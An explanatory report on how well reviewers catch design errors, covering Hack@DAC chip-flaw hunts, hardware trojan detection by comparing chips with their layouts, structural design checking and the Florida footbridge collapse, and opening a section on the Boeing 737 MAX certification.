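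*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) describes how this code becomes a layout. One program translates the code into a list of standard cells and the connections between them. A standard cell is a small ready-made circuit, such as one that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. A second program arranges the cells in rows and runs wires between them in the layers above. Engineers then check the result against the factory's design rules, such as minimum distances. A single violation can make a chip impossible to manufacture. The finished layout is a file that gives the position and shape of everything on the chip.

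Most companies that design chips do not own a modern factory, so they send the layout to a foundry, which makes chips for other companies. When the first chips come back, engineers test them and, if necessary, correct the design and order a new version.

A flaw is much harder to correct once the chips are on sale, because it is part of the circuit. Some processors accept updates to their microcode, an internal layer of instructions, but according to Dessouky and colleagues, this allows only a handful of changes. An update can steer programs around the flaw, but this often slows them considerably. If no workaround exists, the manufacturer may have to recall the product. The boiler manufacturer in the earlier example could send out a corrected program, but a flaw in the processor might mean replacing 100,000 chips.

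### Hack@DAC 2018

Dessouky and colleagues, who included engineers from Intel, used the Hack@DAC competition to study how well people find such flaws. Over 12 weeks in 2018, 54 teams of researchers searched the design code of two open-source chips, a simple one in the first round and a more complex one, PULPissimo, in the final.

The organisers added security features to both chips, including a password for the debugging port, through which engineers can inspect a chip's internal state. They then planted flaws, some modelled on mistakes that manufacturers had disclosed in their own products. They told the teams that the chips were supposed to prevent programs from gaining privileges they had not been given, protect the debugging port from an attacker with physical access to the device, and stop malicious software from disabling the chip.

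The 2019 study *HardFails* lists 31 flaws in PULPissimo. The organisers had planted 21 of them, and the other 10 were already in the design.

Teams could use any method, but all of them read the code and ran simulations, in which a program imitates the chip so that engineers can feed it inputs and watch its signals. Dessouky and colleagues give only a combined result for these two methods. The researchers themselves tried formal tools, where an engineer writes down a property the chip should always have, such as "only privileged programs can change this setting", and the tool searches for a situation that violates it.

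| Flaws in PULPissimo | Total | Found by the teams (reading and simulation) | Found by formal tools | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 21 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Already in the design | 10 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| All | 31 | 19 | 15 | 5 |

(These counts follow the paper's list of flaws. One passage in the text describes two of the 19 as missed by every team, but another names the same mistake as one of the two that teams found most often, so the list is probably right.)

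The teams found 10 of the 21 planted flaws, and this 48% is the better estimate of a detection rate. They also found 9 of the other 10 flaws, which is unsurprising because those flaws are on the list because somebody noticed them. Even 48% overstates an individual reviewer's detection rate, since it pools the reports of all the teams. No single team can have found more than 10 of the planted flaws, and most teams probably found fewer.

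The result for formal tools also overstates how well they would do in practice. Dessouky and colleagues knew what each of the 31 flaws was and where to look, but could express only 17 as properties that the tool could check. An engineer would normally have to think of the right property without knowing about the flaw.

The teams and the tools complemented each other. Five of the 31 flaws escaped both, and about 6 would have done so if their misses had been independent (31 × 12/31 × 16/31). This is more encouraging than the software experiments in which many readers overlooked the same defect.

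### Why the teams missed so many

Dessouky and colleagues put much of the blame on flaws that involve several modules. Reviewers can read each module separately and find nothing wrong, because the problem is in how the modules work together. The teams found 9 of these 16 flaws (56%) and 10 of the 15 confined to one module (67%).

With so few flaws, that difference could easily be due to chance. The number of modules is also a poor guide to how hard a flaw is to find. Of the four flaws that involved the most modules (91, 68, 57 and 43), the teams missed only the one with 57. In each of the other three, the code gave part of the chip the wrong range of memory addresses. Reviewers could find this error by comparing one range with another, or with the one in the documentation, without understanding dozens of modules.

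Finding the flaw involving 57 modules, which was in the encryption unit, required more than a comparison. The chip kept the secret key in memory that other programs could read. This was not visible in the hardware code because the firmware, the basic software that starts the chip, decides where the key goes. The teams and the formal tools both missed the flaw because they examined only the hardware code. They also missed the two other flaws planted in the encryption unit, one of which was an insecure method of scrambling data.

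Flaws can also hide one another. The organisers planted four in the debugging port's password system, which has only 436 lines. The teams found two but missed a counter that could overflow and a check that compared only 31 of the password's 32 bits. Dessouky and colleagues say the many other flaws in the password check helped to mask the counter flaw. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, some reviewers similarly mistook an ordinary bug for the vulnerability they were looking for.

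The teams also had to decide where to look. The two flaws they found most often concerned the debugging port and a setting that controls privileges, both obvious targets for an attacker. No team noticed a flaw in a 227-line module that handles requests to memory. Under certain conditions, the module ignored an error and let the next request through without checking it. Dessouky and colleagues worked out how an ordinary program could exploit this to take control of the whole system. A formal tool found the flaw, but only after considerable effort by people who already knew where it was.

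They found other hard cases in Ariane, a second open-source processor, in which no flaws had been planted. When a program tries to access a forbidden memory address, Ariane takes a different number of clock cycles to refuse than it does for an unused address. Both refusals are correct, but an attacker can time them to learn how the system has arranged its memory. An engineer checking for such a difference would have to follow the signals through at least seven modules, cycle by cycle. Ariane's developers acknowledged the problem.

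### Later competitions and language models

Hack@DAC has continued, with offshoots at other conferences. In 2019, the winning team used a commercial tool that tracks where secrets such as encryption keys can travel within a chip. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Hacking SoC IP Under Pressure*, a team member who worked for the tool's maker said the tool gave them an advantage, but that they also found many flaws by reading code and writing tests.

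Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions*, describe how they searched for flaws in three competitions in 2024 and 2025. The target was OpenTitan, an open-source security chip into which the organisers had planted flaws. They used several methods, and each turned up something serious:

- Simulation showed that debugging functions stayed switched on in chips configured for sale.
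- Formal tools found a path by which software could read parts of an encryption key.
- Lint, a type of tool that flags suspicious patterns in code, led to a start-up check that the chip skipped.
- Fuzzing the simulated chip with generated inputs revealed that the random number source no longer reported its own failures.
- A language model pointed out that someone had disabled a protection against attackers who deduce secrets from physical measurements of the chip.

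Some flaws turned up more than once. For example, formal tools, lint and the language model all pointed to a mistake that could make the chip erase secret data at the wrong time.

Paria and colleagues divided the chip design into modules and picked out those that handled keys, passwords or privileges. For each one, they chose relevant types of weakness from a public catalogue and asked a language model whether the code contained them. When the model flagged a possible flaw, it wrote a property that the chip should satisfy, which the researchers checked with simulation or formal tools. They also used a model to write tests that reproduced flaws they had already described.

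They treat everything the model reports as a candidate until a conventional tool confirms it. A property can be grammatically correct but refer to the wrong signal or describe the chip's reset behavior incorrectly. They apply the same rule to lint warnings and failed tests, many of which have nothing to do with security. To tell which ones do, a reviewer has to know what the chip is supposed to protect, and existing test software often doesn't include that information.

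The model was GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in 2024. It is far behind current models, so its results are a poor guide to what a language model could find today. Paria and colleagues report examples of what they found but no detection rate for any method, so readers can't tell whether teams now find more than the 48% found in 2018. They confirm two earlier findings, that no single method was enough and that many flaws were invisible to anyone who examined one module at a time.

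### Comparing four chips with their layouts

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit, made during design or manufacture. It might leak an encryption key or shut the chip down on command. Many trojans have a trigger that keeps them inactive until a rare combination of signals occurs, so ordinary tests are unlikely to expose them.

A company that receives chips from a foundry can compare them with a trusted reference, the layout it sent. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tested how well this comparison works on real chips. They used four designs from Moos's doctoral research, which foundries had made in four generations of manufacturing technology, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Smaller numbers mean smaller, more densely packed components.

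The researchers could not insert trojans into finished chips. As Innovations Report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains, Moos altered the layout files instead, so that each chip differed from its file as if the foundry had tampered with it. He made ten changes per chip. In four places, the chip now had a working cell where the file showed only filler, which occupies unused space. In six others, the chip had a different type of cell from the one in the file. (An early slide in the researchers' presentation reverses these numbers, but the results table has four and six, and a later analysis of the same images confirms the six.)

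A second group then searched for the changes without knowing where they were. It proceeded in four steps:

1. **Exposing the cells.** The cells are in the lowest layer of a chip, under the wiring. The researchers turned the chip over, then milled and etched away the silicon from the back.
2. **Taking pictures.** An electron microscope took thousands of overlapping images, which software joined together.
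3. **Matching the pictures to the file.** Software lined up the combined image with the layout and cut out a small picture of every cell.
4. **Checking each cell.** Vertical connections, called vias, appear as bright dots. Filler has none, so dots in a filler position suggested an added cell. For the other positions, software compared each picture with one of another cell that had the same label, and flagged those that looked different.

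| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

The group found 37 of the 40 changes (93%). All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The software also raised 517 false alarms, 496 of them about replaced cells and 21 about added ones. Dust and other debris on the chips affected 161 cells.

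The slides' figures add up to 3,410,580 cells, whereas the press release from CASA, the research cluster in Bochum that announced the results, gives about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells. Neither source explains the difference. The larger total probably includes filler cells, which the software also had to check, while the smaller one probably counts only cells that perform a function in the circuit. About one cell in 6,600 caused a false alarm by the larger total, and about one in 3,000 by the smaller. Both rates are low enough for a person to look at every flagged cell.

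Imaging the chips and running the software took about 160 hours, or roughly a sixth of a second per cell, not counting chip preparation. By comparison, the Pvote reviewers spent 12 minutes on each line of code.

Preparing a chip for the microscope destroys it, so a company can inspect only a sample. Inspecting one chip would be enough if the foundry altered every chip, but if it altered one in a hundred, a random sample of five would include an altered chip only about 5% of the time. The images also show only the cells, so they might not reveal a change in the wiring above.

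### Cells that look alike

Puschner and colleagues suspected that noisy images contributed to the misses at 28 nanometres. If so, a better microscope might solve the problem. It would help less if some cells with different functions looked the same.

To find out, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the published images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. For each type of cell, they combined up to 50 pictures to remove the noise and recorded the positions of the vias, then compared the types. In all four sets of standard cells, some types with different functions looked identical or nearly identical in the images. The cells on the 28-nanometre chip were the most alike, with five pairs that had exactly the same pattern. Both explanations were therefore partly right, and Dorschel and colleagues expect the resemblance to increase as components shrink further.

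Their own method, which compares the positions of vias, found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the first study missed. It raised fewer false alarms at 90 and 28 nanometres, slightly more at 40, and over 5,000 at 65, where it counted bright specks in the images as vias. This was an easier test than the original, because the images and earlier results were already public.

A perfect score on these 24 cells does not mean an attacker would be caught. The changes in the first study were at random positions, and the replacements generally looked different from the originals under close inspection. An attacker who knew which cells looked alike could swap only those, just as a dishonest programmer would choose a flaw like the hard one in Pvote.

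Designers can take this option away from the attacker by avoiding the indistinguishable cells. When Dorschel and colleagues laid out a processor at 28 nanometres without any of them, the chip's area grew by 0.013%, and its speed and power consumption changed by less than 0.1%. The foundry could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would have to replace a cell that looked different, and the comparison would reveal the swap.

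This remedy covers only swaps of one standard cell for another. Dorschel and colleagues note that a foundry could also alter a circuit's behaviour by treating the silicon differently, which leaves no obvious trace in the images. More elaborate microscopy can reveal some of these changes, but using it on a whole chip would be expensive.

### Trying to leave no room for a trojan

A designer could try to make the layout so tight that a foundry has no space to add anything, instead of inspecting the finished chip. Knechtel and colleagues tested this idea in a contest they organised from late 2022 to March 2023. Fourteen teams registered, but only four, with 23 designers in total, submitted valid improvements for all six layouts. Each layout was for a circuit that performs encryption or a related task, in a 7-nanometre technology intended for research.

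The defenders made the chips smaller, filled gaps with extra components and shifted cells to break up the remaining free space. They could not use ordinary filler, because an attacker can remove it without affecting the chip. Their layouts also had to obey every design rule and keep the chip fast enough. Three specialists then tried to insert 36 trojans, six for each circuit, with the software engineers normally use for small late corrections. No trojan increased the number of cells by more than 0.5%.

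The defences hindered the attackers but did not stop them. The winning team removed every larger gap from one especially vulnerable layout, but the attackers still fitted in a trojan without breaking a design rule. After the contest, the attackers improved their methods and tried all 36 trojans on the layouts of the three best teams. Knechtel and colleagues conclude that 84% of these 108 attempts would succeed completely, compared with 45% for the methods used during the contest.

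Those percentages are partly estimates. The improved software produced a layout free of violations in only 18 of the 108 attempts (17%). For most of the rest, the attackers judged from a number of trials that an engineer could repair the remaining violations by hand. The defenders also had no chance to respond to the improved methods. Even so, the attackers overcame the defence at least 18 times, so a designer could hardly rely on it.

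The contest did not test detection, and nobody manufactured the chips. Its trojans consisted of added cells, a type of change that Puschner and colleagues found in all 16 cases in their own experiment. It is uncertain whether they would do as well at 7 nanometres, where the components are much smaller than on the chip they had trouble with.

### Why comparison is easier, and what it takes for granted

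The Hack@DAC teams missed 11 of 21 planted flaws, while Puschner and colleagues missed 3 of 40 changes among millions of cells. The changes were not equally difficult, since Moos did not have to build working trojans. But most of the gap probably comes from the difference between hunting for design flaws and comparing silicon with its layout.

A Hack@DAC team had to imagine what an attacker might do with every part of the design, in combination with other modules and the firmware. The group with the microscope only had to check whether each cell matched its label. It did not need to guess the purpose of a change or what would trigger it, so a trojan that stays dormant for ten years would be just as visible as one that acts immediately. Software, which does not tire, could do nearly all the work. The work grows in proportion to the number of cells, whereas the number of possible interactions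 between parts of a design grows much faster. The comparison also ends once every cell has been checked, while the Pvote reviewers had no clear point at which to stop.

All these advantages depend on the layout being trustworthy. Puschner and colleagues state this assumption, and Dorschel and colleagues likewise exclude dishonest employees at the design company, manipulated design software and malicious modules from outside suppliers. If a company had sent PULPissimo to a foundry with all 31 flaws in it, a perfect comparison would have confirmed that the chip matched its design.

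Engineers can also compare a layout with some earlier versions of the design. In the contest, software checked that every tightened layout still performed the same function as the original. Similar checks can confirm that a layout matches the design code it came from. The design code, though, has no earlier version to compare it with, only a specification, and Dessouky and colleagues observe that security specifications are often incomplete and ambiguous. If an AI service wrote the code, the company could verify that the foundry had built what the AI designed. But to find out whether the design was safe, its reviewers would have to search it for flaws, as the teams at Hack@DAC did.

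## Structural engineering: how often checkers catch design errors

A new bridge, like a new chip design, has no trusted reference to compare it against. But bridges obey known physical laws, so an independent check can go as far as calculating all the forces from scratch.

Melchers (1995), in *Human Errors and Structural Reliability*, says the industry has an excellent record and the risk of dying because a structure fails in use is very low. That record is only indirect evidence of how well checkers catch errors, because engineers also prevent failures by giving structures spare strength and mostly building familiar types.

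### From loads to dimensions

An engineer first estimates the loads a structure must carry, including its own weight (the dead load) and the people, furniture or vehicles on it (the live load). The engineer then works out how these loads travel to the ground and how much force each part must resist. That force is the demand on the part, and the most force the part can resist is its capacity. Designing a structure largely means choosing dimensions and materials so that each part's capacity exceeds the demand on it at every stage of construction and use.

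The Hotel New World in Singapore collapsed in 1986, killing 33 people. *What Goes up, Shouldn't Come down* (Love, Lopez and colleagues, 2011) reports that the structural engineer had calculated the live load but left out the building's own weight.

Engineers check for such errors in three ways:

- **Self-checking.** The designers go over their own work.
- **Overview checking.** An experienced engineer looks at the finished design and judges whether the main results are plausible, without repeating the calculations.
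- **Independent detailed checking.** Another engineer examines the design in detail, ideally by redoing the analysis with different methods.

Self-checking costs little and can catch slips such as a misplaced decimal point, but designers who have misunderstood how a structure behaves will probably misunderstand it again. An overview check adds a second person's judgment but may miss a wrong detail in a design that looks sensible as a whole. The detailed check costs the most, but it is the only one that should reveal an error that is both hidden and plausible.

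### Measuring the checkers

Stewart and Melchers (1989), in *Checking Models in Structural Design*, collected data on all three kinds of check. They reassessed engineering undergraduates' examination answers for self-checking and surveyed practising engineers for the other two. They proposed a mathematical model for each kind, covering the effects of error size, available time and the checker's experience, and compared the models with the survey data. Fairly simple models were adequate for parts of the process.

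An overview check of a structural design has its best chance of catching large errors, which are also the most likely to bring the structure down. An experienced engineer should notice a beam at half the proper depth, but one that is 5% too shallow looks like any other beam. Code review differs because a single wrong character may look trivial and still open the whole system to an attacker.

Stewart and Melchers called their data limited and their results preliminary. Students in an examination also work under different conditions from designers in an office, who have more time, can ask colleagues and are designing a building that people will use. A quarter of a century later, de Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri (2014), in *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering*, still found few models that could quantify human error in engineering.

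Researchers can't put dangerous errors into real buildings to test whether checkers find them, so several have used simulations. Stewart (1992), in *Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design*, simulated the calculations for a concrete beam, including mistakes that designers correct themselves. *Error control in member design* describes a similar model for a rafter in a steel-framed building. In that simulation, reliability improved most when each check caught between 60% and 90% of errors, and two separate checks were often enough to virtually eliminate failures from human error.

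As with software, the chances of a miss multiply, so an error that each check finds with probability *p* survives *k* independent checks with probability

(1 − *p*)^*k*

If a large firm's designs contain 100 serious errors and each check catches 60% of the remaining errors, one check leaves 40 and a second leaves 16. If each check catches 90%, the first leaves 10 and the second leaves 1.

Suppose instead that 50 of the errors are easy, with a 90% chance of detection, and the other 50 are hard, with a 30% chance. The average for a single check is still 60%, but after two checks about 25 errors remain instead of 16, and nearly all of them are hard. *Models for Human Error in Structural Reliability* (1985), which represents checking as a series of trials, calls the usual assumption of independence restrictive. The result for the simulated rafter is therefore optimistic, and would carry over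 to real projects only if the second checker looked in places the first had neglected.

### Judging from past collapses

Investigators can also take errors that caused trouble and ask whether a further check would have exposed them. Love and colleagues cite a 1997 estimate by Schneider that rigorous design checks can detect 32% of errors, and that using an independent third party could account for as much as 55%. Their wording leaves it unclear whether the 55% includes the 32%. The share of errors that would escape both checks is 45% if it does and 13% if it doesn't.

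Even without this ambiguity, estimates made in hindsight are weak evidence. Someone who knows that a connection failed can easily believe that a checker would have examined it. A sample of failures also leaves out the errors that checkers caught and those that have not yet caused a failure, so it can't show what share of all errors checkers catch. Investigators also have to imagine a further check done properly, whereas real checks are limited by deadlines and budgets.

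Some failures involve errors that a basic calculation would have revealed. In 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing more than 100 people. The contractor had proposed changing the steel rods that held the walkways, and the change doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. Love and colleagues report that the engineers accepted the change without doing the calculations that would have shown this. The original design had also been too weak, supporting only 60% of the minimum load required by the building code.

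Other errors remained through several reviews. The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis collapsed because steel plates joining its main parts were only half as thick as they should have been. The original reviewers missed this, and the reviewers who examined the bridge when its owners modified it did not correct it. Later reviewers may be especially likely to repeat such an oversight if they assume the old calculations were right because the bridge is still standing.

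### Compulsory checks in Germany and Britain

Some countries prescribe the type of check instead of leaving the choice to the designer. In Germany, the law requires an officially recognised checking engineer to examine the structural calculations for many larger or riskier buildings. Britain requires a separate organisation to do its own calculations for the most complex category of road bridges and similar structures. It tightened its rules after several steel box-girder bridges collapsed during construction around 1970, including Melbourne's West Gate Bridge, where 35 people died.

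Brehm, Wetzel and colleagues (2019), in *Practical examples of successful design review*, call design review the most effective way to remove human errors from a design, and note that most societies have procedures for it. They support their case with examples of successful reviews. These can show how a checker catches an error, but they give little evidence of how often checkers fail because they include only successes.

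Comparing countries with and without compulsory checks would not settle whether the checks work either, because the countries also differ in their building codes, how they train engineers and how carefully they record failures. The case for compulsory checking rests mainly on the reasonable expectation that a competent engineer who redoes an analysis will notice a large discrepancy. The rules help to ensure that somebody redoes it and that the designer can't drop the check to save money.

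### What happens in design offices

Most structures get a lighter review than this. For *State of Internal Design Review Process in Structural Engineering* (2023), Crocker and Eatherton interviewed 22 engineers at 16 American firms. Eleven firms (69%) had a documented review process. Four of the five without one had no more than 100 employees. Usually, the designer checks the work before it goes to the client, a reviewer comments on it, the designer makes changes, and the two discuss any disagreement.

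For buildings, review typically took about 5% as many hours as design, with a range of 3% to 10%. A design that took 1,000 hours would get about 50 hours of review, enough to question the main assumptions and recalculate some critical parts but probably not to reanalyse the whole structure. Of the three bridge engineers, two reported 15% and the third, whose firm specialises in complex bridges, reported 40%.

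Firms also skipped parts of their own procedures, completing the full process on 83% of projects on average. The true figure may be lower, because Crocker and Eatherton entered 50% for firms that said they rarely completed it. The researchers also recruited through their university's contacts and expected participants to present their firms favourably. When asked what they would change, engineers most often wanted more time for review. One firm sometimes reviewed a design after sending it to the client.

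Liability affects how much review a project gets. Firms that did less review on small jobs did not cut it for blocks of flats, because the owners often sue. *Errors in Structural Engineering* (1988) likewise says that engineers take a lively interest in controls when whoever makes an error bears its full cost. Liability can also reduce review when it falls on another firm. When another firm had designed and signed for part of a structure, only a quarter of the participants spot-checked some of its designs, and a fifth checked its assumptions. Most just made sure that the part complied with the intent of the overall design.

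The reviewers' comments most often concerned the load path, the route by which forces reach the ground. They also asked for clearer drawings and questioned how designers had used software. They most often chose to look hardest at the system that resists sideways forces such as wind. Unlike the code reviewers who wrote mostly about naming and code structure, these engineers seem to give much of their attention to whether the design will stand up.

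### Rough estimates that expose large errors

In *Quick Methods*, Hanson (2006) interviewed 35 engineers at nine building design firms to find out how they notice mistakes. The engineers described 67 specific errors and 20 common ones.

| How engineers found the error | Number out of 87 |
|---|---|
| Comparison, such as a hand calculation against a computer result | 23 |
| Resemblance to an earlier project or problem | 22 |
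| Discovery during or after construction | 14 |
| Rules of thumb for sizes and properties | 7 |
| Picturing the load path | 5 |
| Other methods | 14 |
| Not remembered | 2 |

The 14 errors found on site make up 16% of the total, but this is not the share that escapes review, because the engineers could report only errors that somebody had eventually found and may have remembered dramatic ones best. Engineers had found 28 of the 67 specific errors in their own work. The other 39 involved a second person, which Hanson takes as evidence for having someone else look at every design. In a fuller analysis, *How Structural Engineers Find Errors in Analysis and Design Results* (2020), Hanson adds that designers should share responsibility for quality control instead of leaving it to reviewers.

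Hanson compiled ten quick questions from the interviews. One is whether the building weighs what it should. If the software calculates that the supports push up with a total of 800 tonnes, but a rough sum of the floors, walls and contents comes to 1,200, someone has left out part of the load. This check would have exposed the mistake in the Singapore hotel. Another is whether a steel beam follows the rule that its depth should be about one twenty-fourth of its length, or about 15 inches for a 30-foot beam. Others are whether the structure bends in the expected direction, and why one beam is a different size from its neighbours.

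These checks take minutes and don't depend on the details of the original calculation, so they are unlikely to repeat its mistakes. But they mostly test the structure as a whole or its main members. A building can have the right weight, well-proportioned beams and a sensible shape, and still have one connection that is far too weak.

### The Florida footbridge: a joint with too little steel

On 15 March 2018, a footbridge under construction at Florida International University in Miami fell onto the busy road below, killing six people and injuring ten. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, explains the causes in *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019).

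The bridge was a truss, a frame of triangles that carries loads through its sloping and upright members. Most truss bridges are steel and have a truss along each side. This one was concrete, with a single row of members down the middle between the deck and a roof, and the NTSB found no other bridge like it. The joint that failed was at the north end, where the last sloping member and the last upright met the deck.

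The sloping member's horizontal push tended to slide this joint off the end of the deck. Its downward push pressed the concrete surfaces together, which made sliding harder. Steel bars through the joint also resisted sliding.

FIGG Bridge Engineers, the design firm, made two errors. It underestimated the sliding force by about 46%, calculating just under 1 million pounds when four models that federal engineers built after the collapse all gave about 1.8 million. One of FIGG's own computer models had given about 2 million pounds, but the designers used results from other models, and the NTSB could not determine why.

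FIGG also overestimated the joint's capacity. With the values that FIGG chose, the formula in the American bridge code reduces to

capacity = 0.9 × (*A* × *f* + *P*)

Here *A* is the cross-sectional area of the steel bars, *f* is the stress at which they yield, and *P* is the permanent force pressing the surfaces together. The design had 4.8 square inches of steel with a yield strength of 60,000 pounds per square inch, so the steel contributed 0.9 × 4.8 × 60,000, or about 260,000 pounds, and most of the capacity had to come from *P*.

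Engineers normally multiply a structure's weight by 1.25 in case it is heavier than expected. This is cautious when the weight makes a part more likely to fail. But in the term *P*, the weight helps hold the joint in place, so overstating it makes the joint seem stronger. FIGG still used the 1.25, and also included the weight of pedestrians, who might not be there. It calculated a capacity for the joint about 20% higher than the federal engineers did. According to the NTSB, a correct calculation would have required another 13 square inches of steel, bringing the total to nearly four times the original amount.

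### What the reviewing firm left out

Florida required an independent review because the bridge was an unusual type. Under the state's manual, the reviewers had to verify the design with different programs and processes, not just check the designer's calculations. FIGG had planned to give the job to another of its offices and had not budgeted for an outside firm. In June 2016, the state told it to hire one.

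The engineering firm Louis Berger offered to do the review in ten weeks for $110,000. Two competitors bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger then agreed to do nominally the same work in seven weeks for $61,000.

Louis Berger's engineer built a separate computer model of the bridge, as an independent check should. But the model covered only the finished bridge, not the stages of construction, and he checked the forces in the members but not the joints between them. He told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that the budget and time had not been agreed. The firm still certified that it had verified the plans and that they met the requirements.

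The missing check may not have taken much work. FIGG's model of the finished bridge had produced the 2-million-pound force at this joint, so Louis Berger's model probably contained a similar force in the sloping member. The engineer would still have had to calculate the horizontal component of that force and compare it with the joint's strength. An independent model helps only at the points where someone compares force with strength.

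Louis Berger also lacked the state's approval to review complex concrete bridges. The state had rejected its application in 2013 but later mistakenly listed it as approved on a website, and FIGG did not ask for the official letter. The manual didn't explicitly require reviewers to check every joint. The NTSB concluded that such a requirement, with a qualified reviewer, might have prevented the collapse.

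Engineers at FIGG had also checked the calculations before the outside review, so the design had officially passed two checks. In the rafter simulation, two checks were often sufficient. A survey of failures could easily count this one as preventable by an independent check, even though the bridge had officially already had one.

### Cracks that engineers saw and discounted

The structure then showed warning signs, which defective programs rarely do. On 24 February 2018, workers removing the temporary supports beside the road heard a loud crack and found damage at the joint. On 10 March, a crew moved the span into place above the road and released the tension in steel rods inside the sloping member. The cracks grew quickly, eventually reaching more than 40 times the 0.016-inch width that engineers often accept in reinforced concrete.

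The contractor sent FIGG photographs of the cracks on 12 March and wrote that some were large and worrying. FIGG replied the next day that the cracks were not a safety issue, and repeated this after investigating further. On the morning of 15 March, FIGG's lead engineer inspected the cracks in person and then told a meeting of the contractor, the university, the state and the inspection firm that there was no safety concern.

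FIGG decided to tighten the rods again. It reasoned that the cracks had been smaller when the rods were tight and that the work would only restore an earlier condition, so it did not arrange an independent review. At the meeting, the inspection firm asked for a review of the repairs, but the crew was already preparing to start. Because the member sloped, the tightening added about 1.6 times as much sliding force as useful pressure on the joint. Just after the crew finished, the bridge fell on traffic waiting at a red light, killing one worker and five people in vehicles.

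West Gate had also collapsed during an attempted repair. Workers had placed concrete blocks on one half of a span to line it up with the other half. The weight buckled the steel, and the span fell when they removed bolts to flatten the buckle.

In Miami, people who had not designed the bridge noticed the problem and reported it repeatedly. This did no good because they relied on the designer, whose calculations were wrong, to judge how serious it was, and nobody closed the road in the meantime. The Hack-a-Vote auditors had a related difficulty when they noticed suspicious code but couldn't explain what it did.

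### How safety margins absorb errors

Structural engineers don't have to find every error, because they design structures to be stronger than they calculate is necessary. American bridge engineers multiply each expected load by a load factor, usually above 1, and multiply the calculated strength by a resistance factor below 1. The Florida design used 1.25 for the structure's weight, 1.75 for pedestrians and 0.9 for the strength of the joint.

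In a simplified example, a footbridge weighs 100 tonnes and may carry 40 tonnes of people. With these factors, the design load is 1.25 × 100 + 1.75 × 40, or 195 tonnes. The calculated strength must be at least 195 / 0.9, or about 217 tonnes, although the expected load is 140 tonnes.

If the designer underestimates all the loads by 30%, the bridge will have a strength of about 152 tonnes and can still carry a full crowd. If the designer underestimates them by 46%, as FIGG did at the joint, the strength drops to 117 tonnes, which is enough for the empty bridge but not for the crowd. If the designer also overestimates the strength by 20%, the actual strength falls to about 98 tonnes, and the bridge can't hold up its own weight.

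The NTSB explains that these factors cover uncertainty about loads and building materials. According to Hanson, they also cover most of the simplifications engineers make when they analyse a structure, but not human error. The factors may absorb a moderate mistake, but only by using up strength the structure might need for something else. Clients and designers can also cut the margin to save money. In 2004, part of a terminal roof at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris collapsed and killed four people. Love and colleagues cite sources close to the inquiry who said that everyone involved had worked as near to the limits as possible to reduce costs.

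Extra members can provide another margin of safety by carrying the load if one part fails. The Florida bridge had only one load path, so the failure of a single joint brought down the span. FIGG had wrongly classed the bridge as having more than one path, but the code's adjustment for a single path was only 5%, and the NTSB found that applying it would not have prevented the collapse.

### Gradual behaviour and building codes

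Margins work because structures usually respond gradually. A beam that is 1% thinner is slightly weaker, and a crowd that is 1% heavier bends it slightly more. Engineers can therefore calculate a few severe cases and be fairly confident about the milder ones in between. They can also load a structure in steps and watch how it moves. A programmer can't make a program 50% stronger, and a program that handles one input correctly can fail on a similar one, as the boiler program would fail only on its planted date.

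A slender column can carry an increasing load with little visible change and then suddenly buckle, and cracked concrete can shift forces onto parts that were never meant to carry them. Rough estimates and successful trials give the least reassurance in these cases. Some of the engineers Crocker and Eatherton interviewed paid special attention to stability and to parts that could break without warning.

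Codes of practice also help checkers by listing which loads to consider and which formulas to use. Several countries have revised their codes after collapses, as Love and colleagues describe, so engineers can benefit from failures elsewhere. A code is less helpful when a design is new. The American bridge code and Florida's guidelines had no specific discussion of alternative load routes in concrete structures, and designers still had to choose the right model and factor when applying the code's rules for the sliding joint. After the collapse, the NTSB recommended adding to both sets of rules and requiring reviewers of unusual bridges in Florida to check the forces at every joint.

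Checkers could draw on this accumulated experience when reviewing conventional buildings designed by an AI service. For structures as unusual as the Miami bridge, they would have fewer precedents and would need to do more of the analysis themselves.

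## The Boeing 737 MAX: a flawed design that passed certification

Before an airliner may carry passengers, an aviation authority must certify that its design meets safety regulations, a process that can take five years. In March 2017, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, a more fuel-efficient version of an aircraft that dates from 1967. On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

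As with the Florida footbridge, reviewers had approved the 737 MAX's design. After the second crash, the FAA asked 29 specialists, mainly from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, to find out how it had been approved. They reported their findings in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure spent 18 months on a second investigation, which led to the committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

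### What MCAS did

An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle between its nose and its direction of flight, becomes so large that the wings lose lift. The 737 MAX has a sensor on each side of the nose to measure this angle. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat in a different place, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. To make the aircraft handle like its predecessors, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the angle of attack became too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

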